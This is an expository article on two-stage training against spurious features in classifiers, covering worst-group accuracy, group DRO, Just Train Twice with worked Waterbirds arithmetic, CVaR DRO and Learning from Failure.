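# Two-stage training against spurious features: finding what a model relies on, changing the data and retraining

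## Why ordinary training relies on spurious features, and how the failure is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. It learns from examples that people have already labelled, and some of what predicts the label in those examples has nothing to do with the label's meaning. In a typical photo collection, ducks mostly appear in front of water, so water predicts "duck", but it doesn't help identify a duck on a lawn. Researchers call a cue a spurious feature if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. A core feature, such as the shape of the bill, is part of what the label means and keeps predicting it when conditions change.

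Two-stage training is a family of methods for reducing a classifier's reliance on spurious features. The developer trains a first model normally, uses its mistakes or explanations to find the training examples or image regions that cause this reliance, changes the data, and trains again. Whether the second round is worth the effort depends on why the first one fails and how the errors are counted.

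Ordinary training here means empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take $n$ training examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a model $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that is large when a prediction is badly wrong. ERM looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The average loss gives every example the same weight and does not distinguish a feature that helps define the label from one that merely occurs with it. Relying on a cue that is right 95% of the time lowers this loss a great deal.

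### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The usual test case is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the background is water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. The combinations of label and background form four groups. In general, a group is the set of examples that share a label $y$ and a value $a$ of the spurious attribute. The minority groups are those where predicting the label from the attribute would give the wrong answer.

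Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, are waterbirds on land. The largest group, landbirds on land, has 3,498 images according to *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the 95% rule determines the sizes of the other two groups. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports an ERM network's test accuracy on each group, so the average can be calculated by hand.

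| Group | Training images | Share | ERM accuracy | Points added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% | 72.44 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% | 21.23 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% | 2.81 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% | 0.85 |

The last column adds up to an average accuracy of 97.3%. The average would still have been 96.5% if the network had got every waterbird on land wrong. A classifier that used only the background would score 95%.

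Worst-group accuracy removes the weighting by size. It is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

Worst-group accuracy is 72.6% for the network in the table and 0% for the classifier that uses only the background. Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because accuracy measured on only a handful of waterbirds on land would be too noisy. Sagawa and colleagues then reweight the result to match the training proportions. Without that reweighting, the network's average on the same test images would be about 86%.

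### Simple features come first

Networks rely on the background partly because they learn it faster. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with an experiment that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits. Each example joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, with a 0 always paired with a car and a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the trained networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph for another didn't change their predictions. Larger networks, regularisation (constraints that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), adversarial training and ensembles made no difference.

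A model with two inputs can show when training initially favors the spurious feature over the core one. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the spurious attribute $a$ agree with it with probability $\alpha$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a toy model in which a linear classifier receives the pair $(\beta_c y,\ \beta_s a)$, where $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the core and spurious features. Starting from zero, the first training step raises the core weight in proportion to $\beta_c$. It raises the spurious weight in proportion to $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$, because the examples where $a$ and $y$ disagree cancel part of the increase from the majority. The spurious weight therefore grows more when $\beta_s(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$. With the 95% match of Waterbirds, this happens when the spurious feature is more than about 11%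 stronger than the core feature, and with balanced groups it never happens.

In a nonlinear network a small lead grows. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs consist of patches: one carries the core feature, one the spurious feature, and the rest are noise. They tracked how closely the network's filters line up with each feature. If $x_t$ is that alignment after $t$ steps, then roughly

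$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta A x_t^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ depends on the feature's strength and on the majority's share of the data, $\hat\alpha$. Growth proportional to the square feeds on itself, so the feature with the larger $A$ runs away while the other hardly moves from its starting value. The spurious feature wins when $\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3(2\hat\alpha - 1)$. Taken literally, at $\hat\alpha = 0.95$ an advantage in strength of under 4% would do. By the end of the phase they analysed, the network predicts $a$ instead of $y$. Its average accuracy is then $\alpha$ and its worst-group accuracy is 0. Imbalance alone does not doom the network, though: if the core feature is the stronger of the two, training picks it up quickly even from lopsided data.

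That analysis uses a cubic activation function, chosen to make the mathematics tractable. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result for standard ReLU units and stochastic gradient descent. Their label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, so neither input predicts it alone, while a third input agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, the minority. The network learns the third input exponentially fast. It then classifies the majority examples correctly and with confidence, so they contribute little to further updates. Learning of the exclusive-or stays suppressed, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn it without the shortcut. Accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority as the input dimension grows.

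The proof needs $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, which is a harsher condition than the fixed 5% in Waterbirds. For a fixed $\lambda$, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, but it is more hopeful. It suggests that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or as well, in a separate set of units, without forgetting the shortcut. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which returns to the digit-and-photograph images, is also encouraging. It treats the top-ranked components of a network's spectrum as its main features, and finds that networks generally do learn the photograph half. Whether a network has learned the core feature affects the choice of remedy, because refitting only the last layer can work if the feature is present but unused, but not if training never produced it.

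It is less clear whether training favours simplicity itself. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how training unfolds, reviews evidence that networks learn differences between class averages first, then covariances, and higher-order statistics only later. It also raises the possibility that the bias is really towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that these happen to be simple because of nature or how we collect data. Waterbirds cannot separate the two explanations, since its backgrounds are both easy to learn and frequent. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression. A complex feature takes more bits to describe, so it improves compression only when there is enough data for it to save more bits on the labels than it adds. More data can therefore rule out a shortcut, but the shortcut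 in Waterbirds has only 240 exceptions, so replacing it with a more complex feature would save few bits on the labels.

### Memorising the exceptions

ERM keeps lowering the loss on the exceptions too, but a large network can fit them without correcting its reliance on the spurious feature. The Waterbirds networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but reached only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group at test time because they had fitted the exceptions using details that did not carry over to new photographs.

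In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested how model size affects reliance on spurious features. A model is overparameterised when it has more capacity than it needs to fit every training example. Plain ERM did badly on the worst group at any size, so they used a loss that counts each group equally and varied the size. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. The large networks, which had no training error, had a worst-group test error above 60%, even though their average error was lower.

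One explanation is that training prefers solutions that memorise few examples. In Waterbirds, a rule based on the background leaves 240 exceptions to memorise. If a rule based on the bird itself got 10% of images wrong, because some birds are small or half hidden, it would leave about 480, so training would favour the background rule. In a linear version of the problem, more memorisation requires larger weights. The size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the core feature.

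The accompanying theorem states that a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but it applies only when the majority share is above 99.9%, so the simulations are probably better evidence. With a 90% majority, worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to around 55% for very large ones. Increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error when the experimenters balanced the groups or replaced the spurious features with noise. Deleting majority examples from CelebA until all groups were the same size left 3.4% of the data, and training a large network on that subset reduced worst-group error to 15.1%.

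The network first learns the shortcut, which classifies most of the training data correctly, and later memorises the remaining examples. Before it memorises these exceptions, it gets them wrong, and Just Train Twice uses those errors to decide which examples to upweight in a second round of training.

### The datasets that recur

In Sagawa and colleagues' version of CelebA, the task is to classify a person's hair as blond or dark, and gender is the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. In Liu and colleagues' results, ERM did poorly on only one of the two groups that go against the correlation, scoring 47.2% on blond men but 95.1% on dark-haired women. Blond hair is also the rarer label, at 15% of the training set, so the effect of gender is hard to separate from the effect of label imbalance.

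In MultiNLI, a text task, the model must decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" for contradictions, so negation is the spurious attribute. The three labels, each with and without negation, make six groups. The training set has 206,175 sentence pairs, of which 1,521 are in the smallest group, entailment with negation.

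CivilComments is a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The version in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) has 450,000 comments and records which of eight identities each one mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each identity with each label gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. ERM reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on the worst group. Much of the gap comes from label imbalance rather than the identities, since sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%.

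The ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge measures reliance on backgrounds without group labels. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped images from the photo collection ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated foregrounds from backgrounds. Their Mixed-Same test images put each object on the background of another image of the same class, while Mixed-Rand images use a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two sets is called the background gap. Both sets use pasted images, so the gap discounts the damage that pasting does. In 2020 the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on just the nine classes. Networks trained only on backgrounds still reached 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

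### Changed proportions and unseen attributes

These benchmarks differ in whether every test group also appears in training. We can write the training distribution as a mixture of groups, $P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, and the test distribution as $P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$. In Waterbirds, every group appears in both mixtures, and only the proportions change. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, but a developer can find them and give them more weight. If a test group has $\alpha_g = 0$, the training set has no examples of it to upweight. Waterbirds has no images of waterbirds in car parks, for example, so a model will handle such an image only if it has learned to recognize the bird without a familiar background.

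Yang and colleagues further divide changes of proportion into three types. In a spurious correlation, an attribute is tied to a label in training but not at test time. In attribute imbalance, some attribute values are rare within a label, and in class imbalance, some labels are rare. They use the term "attribute generalisation" for cases where attributes are missing from training. They classify Waterbirds and CelebA under both spurious correlation and class imbalance, and Waterbirds under attribute imbalance too. MultiNLI has attribute imbalance, CivilComments has attribute and class imbalance, and the ImageNet backgrounds test attribute generalisation. A gain on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will help on ImageNet-9. There are also doubts about how well any of these benchmarks represents real use.

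### Group DRO and the cost of group labels

If every training example carries a group label, the obvious move is to train for the worst group directly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the largest of the group averages, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\, g_i = g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

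Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then updates the model on each example in proportion to its group's weight. If the network fits every training example, almost no loss is left in any group, and reweighting the groups has little effect. On CelebA, group DRO and ERM both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which prevented a perfect fit, group DRO rose to 86.7% while ERM fell to 37.8%.

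Liu and colleagues treat group DRO as an oracle, the upper reference point for methods that train without group labels. Their comparison shows how far ERM falls below it.

| Dataset | ERM average | ERM worst group | Group DRO average | Group DRO worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
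| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

Papers often report a method's gain as the share of this gap that it closes. The upper end of the gap is a convention rather than a proven limit, so another method could beat it. The lower end depends on the training settings, and almost any method looks good against a badly tuned baseline. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 6.7% when Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data and 60.0% when they trained to convergence. The 72.6% in the table comes from settings that Liu and colleagues chose for worst-group accuracy on validation data.

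Group labels take a lot of work to collect because someone has to inspect every example for an attribute other than its label. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released the original CivilComments data, which has nearly 2 million comments, but only 450,000 of them have identity annotations. *WILDS* leaves out about 1.5 million comments that have a toxicity label but no identity label.

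Someone also has to know beforehand which attribute to annotate, though a rough guess can help. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, and group DRO over the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% on the original worst group. But each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, and the eight identities in CivilComments, crossed with the toxicity label, already make 512 groups.

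## Just Train Twice: upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, which most developers don't have. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces those labels with a guess based on a first model's mistakes on the training set. A network that relies on the background will misclassify many waterbirds on land, so its mistakes give a rough list of the images that need more weight, without anyone having to label the backgrounds.

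### The algorithm

JTT has four steps:

1. Train a first model with ERM for $T$ epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set.
2. Run this model on the same training set and collect every example it misclassifies. These examples are the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set in which each member of $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example appears once.
4. Train a fresh model on the new set with ERM, and discard the first one.

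If $\hat f_1$ is the first model, the error set is

$$E = \{(x_i, y_i) : \hat f_1(x_i) \neq y_i\}$$

Repeating an example $\lambda$ times adds its loss $\lambda$ times, so the second round of training minimises

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, Just Train Twice is the same as ERM. A developer who includes 1 among the factors to try should therefore do no worse than ERM, if there is enough validation data to pick the best factor reliably.

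The formula contains no groups, but Liu and colleagues chose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the regularisation strength by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They settled on 60 epochs and a factor of 100 for Waterbirds, one epoch and a factor of 50 for CelebA, and two epochs and a factor of 6 for the two text datasets. The sample commands in their released code match these values for the image datasets, but the MultiNLI command repeats the errors four times instead of six.

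### Why both models need restraint

Once a large network has memorised the exceptions, the error set is empty and the second round is just ERM, so training of the first model has to stop while it still gets the exceptions wrong.

The first model's training can also stop too soon. Sagawa and colleagues stopped one Waterbirds network after a single epoch, when it correctly classified only 7.1% of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Its error set would contain about 52 of those images, but also about 610 others, because its accuracy on the whole training set was 86.2%. When Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high from 40 to 60 epochs and lower on either side.

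Those epoch counts depend on the other settings. The Waterbirds runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty on large weights 10,000 times the usual one. With the same penalty and learning rate, Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM network for 300 epochs, and it still correctly classified only 35.7% of the training waterbirds on land. Early stopping was therefore only part of what kept the first model from fitting the exceptions, since the penalty alone would have kept some of them in the error set.

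JTT assumes that the network learns the shortcut before the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption lacked a theoretical basis, and their exclusive-or proof partly supplies one. The part of the proof that covers early training, when JTT collects its error set, holds even when the minority share is fixed.

The second model's training also has to be limited, but for a different reason. Extra weight on an example has little effect once the network fits that example perfectly, as happened with group DRO on CelebA. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied what the weights do before that point, using rare classes, a simpler case than hidden groups. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart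 by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it didn't separate the two rare digits until step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it learned all these distinctions at a similar pace and was classifying both common and rare digits by about step 70.

In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the training labels. If common classes have $R$ times as many examples as rare ones, the distinctions among common classes are about $\sqrt{R}$ times stronger, so with $R = 10$ the network learns them about three times sooner. Suitable weights remove this difference. But training eventually reaches the same solution with or without the weights, so they help only if training stops early enough or something prevents a perfect fit. In JTT's Waterbirds runs, the second model had the same heavy penalty as the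 first, and Liu and colleagues kept the version from the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

### A worked example on Waterbirds

Recall and precision measure how well the error set captures a group. Recall is the fraction of the group that is in the error set, and precision is the fraction of the error set that comes from the group. For waterbirds on land, recall was 87.5% and precision was 19.1%, so the error set held 49 of the group's 56 images and about $49 / 0.191 \approx 257$ images in total.

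The other 208 images can also be split by group, because Liu and colleagues report each group's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. Enrichment was 15.92 for waterbirds on land, 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. The counts below are approximations calculated from these figures.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images after 100-fold repetition | Share before | Share after |
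|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 | 6,916 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,521 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.9% |

The new training set has about 30,200 images, so each epoch takes about six times as long as before. Its smallest group is landbirds on land, which made up almost three quarters of the original data.

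More than half of the images in the error set are waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label. Liu and colleagues attribute this to label imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and a half-trained network tends to predict the more common label. In a conference talk, they also suggested that the water is hard to see in these images.

The second model behaves differently because the background is a much weaker predictor in the new data. A rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time in the original data but 61% of the time in the new data, which is worse than always answering "waterbird" (64%). Waterbird is the more likely label on either background, so the background alone is almost no help in predicting the label, and a network must use features of the bird to reach a low loss. JTT achieves this without balancing the groups,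 and without identifying 116 of the 184 landbirds on water.

### Results in the 2021 report

Liu and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. Both models were pretrained on large general datasets. The last column is the share of the gap between ERM and group DRO that JTT closed.

| Dataset | ERM worst group | JTT worst group | Group DRO worst group | ERM average | JTT average | Gap closed |
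|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 95% |

On average, JTT gained 16.2 points on the worst group and closed 75% of the gap. The 75% comes from the results in the table, but Liu and colleagues reported 85% in the abstract published in the conference proceedings and 73% in their talk. JTT also did better on all four datasets than Learning from Failure, an earlier method that trains its two models side by side.

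JTT lowered average accuracy by a mean of 4.2 points across the datasets, with losses ranging from 1.5 points on CivilComments to 7.6 on CelebA. Some loss is normal when a model stops relying on a cue that works for most of the data, and group DRO lost a mean of 2.8 points on the same datasets. JTT's loss on CelebA is harder to explain this way, because group DRO kept 92.9% average accuracy there and also did better on the worst group.

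Group DRO differs from JTT in both its training objective and its use of group labels, so plain reweighting with known groups is a closer comparison. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks this way, sampling every group equally often, and reached 88.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI. JTT came within about two points of these results on the image datasets and did better on MultiNLI. These figures have a sampling error of one to three points, so on images JTT's guessed weights did about as well as weights based on true group labels.

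Later tests were less favourable to JTT. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), for example, JTT reached 75.6% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, while a tuned ERM network reached 79.7%.

### Why the gain varies between datasets

The same arithmetic as in the Waterbirds example can be done for the other datasets. Suppose a group makes up a share $s$ of the training data, a fraction $r$ of the group is in the error set, and the error set is a share $e$ of all the data. After repetition the group's share is

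$$s' = \frac{s\,[1 + (\lambda - 1)\,r]}{1 + (\lambda - 1)\,e}$$

As $\lambda$ grows, this approaches $sr/e$, the precision. So however often the developer repeats the errors, the group's share of the new training set can't exceed its share of the error set.

Here the worst group is the one on which ERM had the lowest test accuracy. For MultiNLI, this group consists of neutral sentence pairs with a negation word. The precision and the original shares come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest is calculated from their rounded figures.

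| Dataset | Error set as a share of training data | Worst group's share before | Worst group's share after | Upper limit (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 1.2% | 16% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 9% | 0.9% | 8% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 30% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 11% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 7.8% |

JTT closed only half the gap on MultiNLI, probably because repeating the examples the first model got wrong hardly changed the balance between groups. These errors made up about 30% of the training pairs, and most had little to do with negation. Entailments with a negation word, the smallest group and one where the shortcut gives the wrong label, were only 1.14 times as common in the error set as in the training data. For contradictions without a negation word, the ratio was 1.35.

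*Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) found wrongly annotated examples in JTT's error sets for MultiNLI and for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In one MultiNLI pair, the first sentence reports a man's view that no promising treatments exist, and the second says he claimed that effective ones do. The annotation was "entailment" and the model answered "contradiction", so JTT would have upweighted an example with the wrong label. Removing outliers from the error set before the second round of training improved either worst-group or overall accuracy on both datasets.

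On CivilComments, by contrast, the worst group's share rises only to 3.4%, yet JTT closed 95% of the gap. This may be because the first model had learned to call nearly everything non-toxic. In the error set, all eight groups of toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and every non-toxic group was almost absent. Since the error set was 11% of the training data, the first model missed roughly 97% of the toxic comments that mention an identity and wrongly flagged 1% or less of the non-toxic ones.

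Repeating the first model's errors six times therefore comes close to class balancing, which uses only the ordinary labels. JTT's 69.3% is almost identical to the 69.2% that class balancing reached in WILDS, and Liu and colleagues caution that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. So although this dataset has the largest entry in the "gap closed" column, it provides the weakest evidence that JTT finds spurious features.

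Label imbalance also affects the error set on CelebA. Blond men were 10.44 times as common in the error set as in the training data, but blond women, for whom the shortcut works, were 5.42 times as common and made up roughly three quarters of the set. Dark-haired women, who go against the correlation, hardly appeared in it, but this did no harm because ERM already did well on them.

### What the error set has to contain

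Liu and colleagues tested which properties of the error set matter by altering it and retraining the second model. In one Waterbirds test, they replaced each image in the set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.0%, a difference smaller than the sampling error. The particular images therefore seem to matter very little, as long as each group's share of the error set stays the same. This counts against the idea that JTT works by finding especially instructive images.

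Removing all the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy more, by 6 points to 80.7%, even though the shortcut gives the right label for those images. Liu and colleagues again explain the drop by noting that waterbirds are the rarer label and need the extra weight.

The counts from the worked example suggest a further reason. Without those 136 images in the error set, the enlarged training set would have about 6,900 landbirds on water but only 1,057 waterbirds on water, so 87% of the images with water backgrounds would show landbirds. A rule that labels birds on water as landbirds and birds on land as waterbirds would be right on about 70% of all the images, so the repetition would have replaced one shortcut with its opposite. Part of the drop could also come from the repetition factor. Liu and colleagues note that in a related test they kept the settings tuned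 for the full error set, and a smaller factor might have suited the reduced set better.

Another of their experiments supports the emphasis on balance. They drew the replacements from all images that follow the correlation, without matching the group. Most such images are landbirds on land, so this swap would have removed most of the extra waterbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy dropped substantially. Replacing the images that go against the correlation with random ones of the same kind lowered it only slightly.

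Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight exactly the examples that break the correlation. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than ERM but well below JTT. On CelebA this approach gives extra weight to dark-haired women, who don't need it, and none to blond women, whose label is rare. JTT upweights the first model's errors whatever their cause, including label imbalance, and here that worked better than upweighting exactly the exceptions to the shortcut.

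### Recomputing the error set, and CVaR DRO

Just Train Twice normally keeps using the discarded first model's mistakes as the error set throughout the second round of training. Liu and colleagues tried updating this set on Waterbirds. They trained the first model for 50 epochs, then replaced the error set with the second model's current mistakes every $K$ epochs during the second round. They retuned the other settings for each value of $K$.

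| Epochs between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never (standard JTT) | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |

Updating every 10 or 20 epochs seriously hurt performance, while updating every 30 or 50 did not. The 88.6% is slightly above the standard result, but the difference is small enough to be chance. These results come from one dataset, and performance didn't fall steadily as updates became more frequent, since updating every 20 epochs did worse than every 10. Still, the second model evidently needs to train for a long time on the same example weights.

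A likely reason is that, with frequent updates, the upweighted waterbirds on land leave the error set and return to a weight of 1 once the second model learns to classify them. Training then favors the images that replace them, which can undo what the model learned about the waterbirds. With a fixed set, the waterbirds on land keep their extra weight even after the model gets them right.

This bears on an older way of protecting unlabelled groups, which minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest losses. Written as a distributionally robust problem, hence the name CVaR DRO, it lets an adversary choose a weight $q_i$ for each example, up to a limit:

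$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta, \alpha) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1,\;\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

The adversary does best by putting the maximum weight on the highest losses until the total reaches 1, which takes $\alpha n$ examples. An equivalent form replaces the adversary with a threshold $\eta$:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta, \alpha) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) - \eta\big) \right\}$$

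At the best $\eta$, only examples with losses above the threshold affect the training.

CVaR is appealing because it gives a guarantee without group labels. If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, its average loss cannot exceed CVaR, the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. Minimising CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every group at least that large, including groups nobody has thought of.

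Finding the highest losses in the whole dataset at every step would be slow. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) showed in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it is enough to take the highest losses within each minibatch, the small random sample of examples used for a single update. Their bound on the resulting error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\alpha b}$ for a batch of $b$ examples, and in their experiments with linear models the error was already negligible at batches of 10. Their guarantees cover convex losses, where every local minimum is global, so they don't carry over directly to deep networks.

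Liu and colleagues adapted this implementation for their comparison. CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. By the same measure as before, it closed about 21% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, compared with 75% for JTT.

They then tracked which examples CVaR DRO upweighted during training. On Waterbirds the best setting was $\alpha = 0.2$, so the method upweighted about 960 images at a time, nearly four times as many as in JTT's error set. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of these images, compared with 19% of JTT's error set. At some points only about 20% of the waterbirds on land were upweighted. On MultiNLI, where $\alpha$ was 0.5, the worst group's share of the upweighted half fell steadily.

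A smaller $\alpha$ focuses the method more narrowly but leaves it fewer examples to learn from. For CelebA the best value was 0.00852, equal to the share of blond men in the training set. At that value, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the highest-loss examples than of JTT's error set, but there were so few of these examples that they included only 13% of the blond men, while JTT's error set included nearly 95%. With batches of 128 images, the method learns from only about one image per batch, which may partly explain why average accuracy fell to 82.5%.

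The guarantee has a drawback. It covers every possible subset of the right size, and the worst subset is usually a mix of hard examples from several groups. That subset also tends to include bad data. *DORO* (2021) traced the unstable performance of CVaR DRO and a related method on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, to outliers, which are more common among the highest losses than in the data as a whole. Accuracy fluctuated during training even as the loss fell smoothly, and it became good and stable once the outliers were removed.

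## Other signals for finding the examples where the shortcut fails

Just Train Twice has to collect its error set before the first model memorises the exceptions. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) points out that a developer therefore can't apply it to a finished network without access to the earlier stages of training. Several methods are designed to avoid this problem by making the first model rely more heavily on the shortcut or by measuring something other than its errors.

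### Making the first model more biased

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) began *Learning from Failure* with an experiment on handwritten digits, coloured so that 99% of the examples of each digit had the same colour. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unlinked, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unlinked data. A network trained to name the colour instead scored 99.97%, so it was not misled by the digit, which was equally predictive. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) found the same asymmetry in medical images. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned which source an X-ray came from, while one trained to name the source learned little about the disease.

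In the harmful direction, the loss on images that followed the shortcut soon fell to almost nothing. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and started to fall only later. Learning from Failure widens this difference by training two networks side by side on the same minibatches. The first, $f_B$, is deliberately biased. It minimises the generalised cross-entropy

$$\text{GCE}(p, y) = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

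where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $\text{CE} = -\log p_y$. The difference shows up in the gradient, which determines how each example changes the parameters:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\, \frac{\partial\, \text{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

With $q = 0.5$, for example, the multiplier is 0.95 when the network gives an image's label 90% probability and 0.32 when it gives the label 10%. Early in training, the images whose labels get high probabilities are mostly those that follow the shortcut. Training therefore reinforces the shortcut and does little to fit the exceptions.

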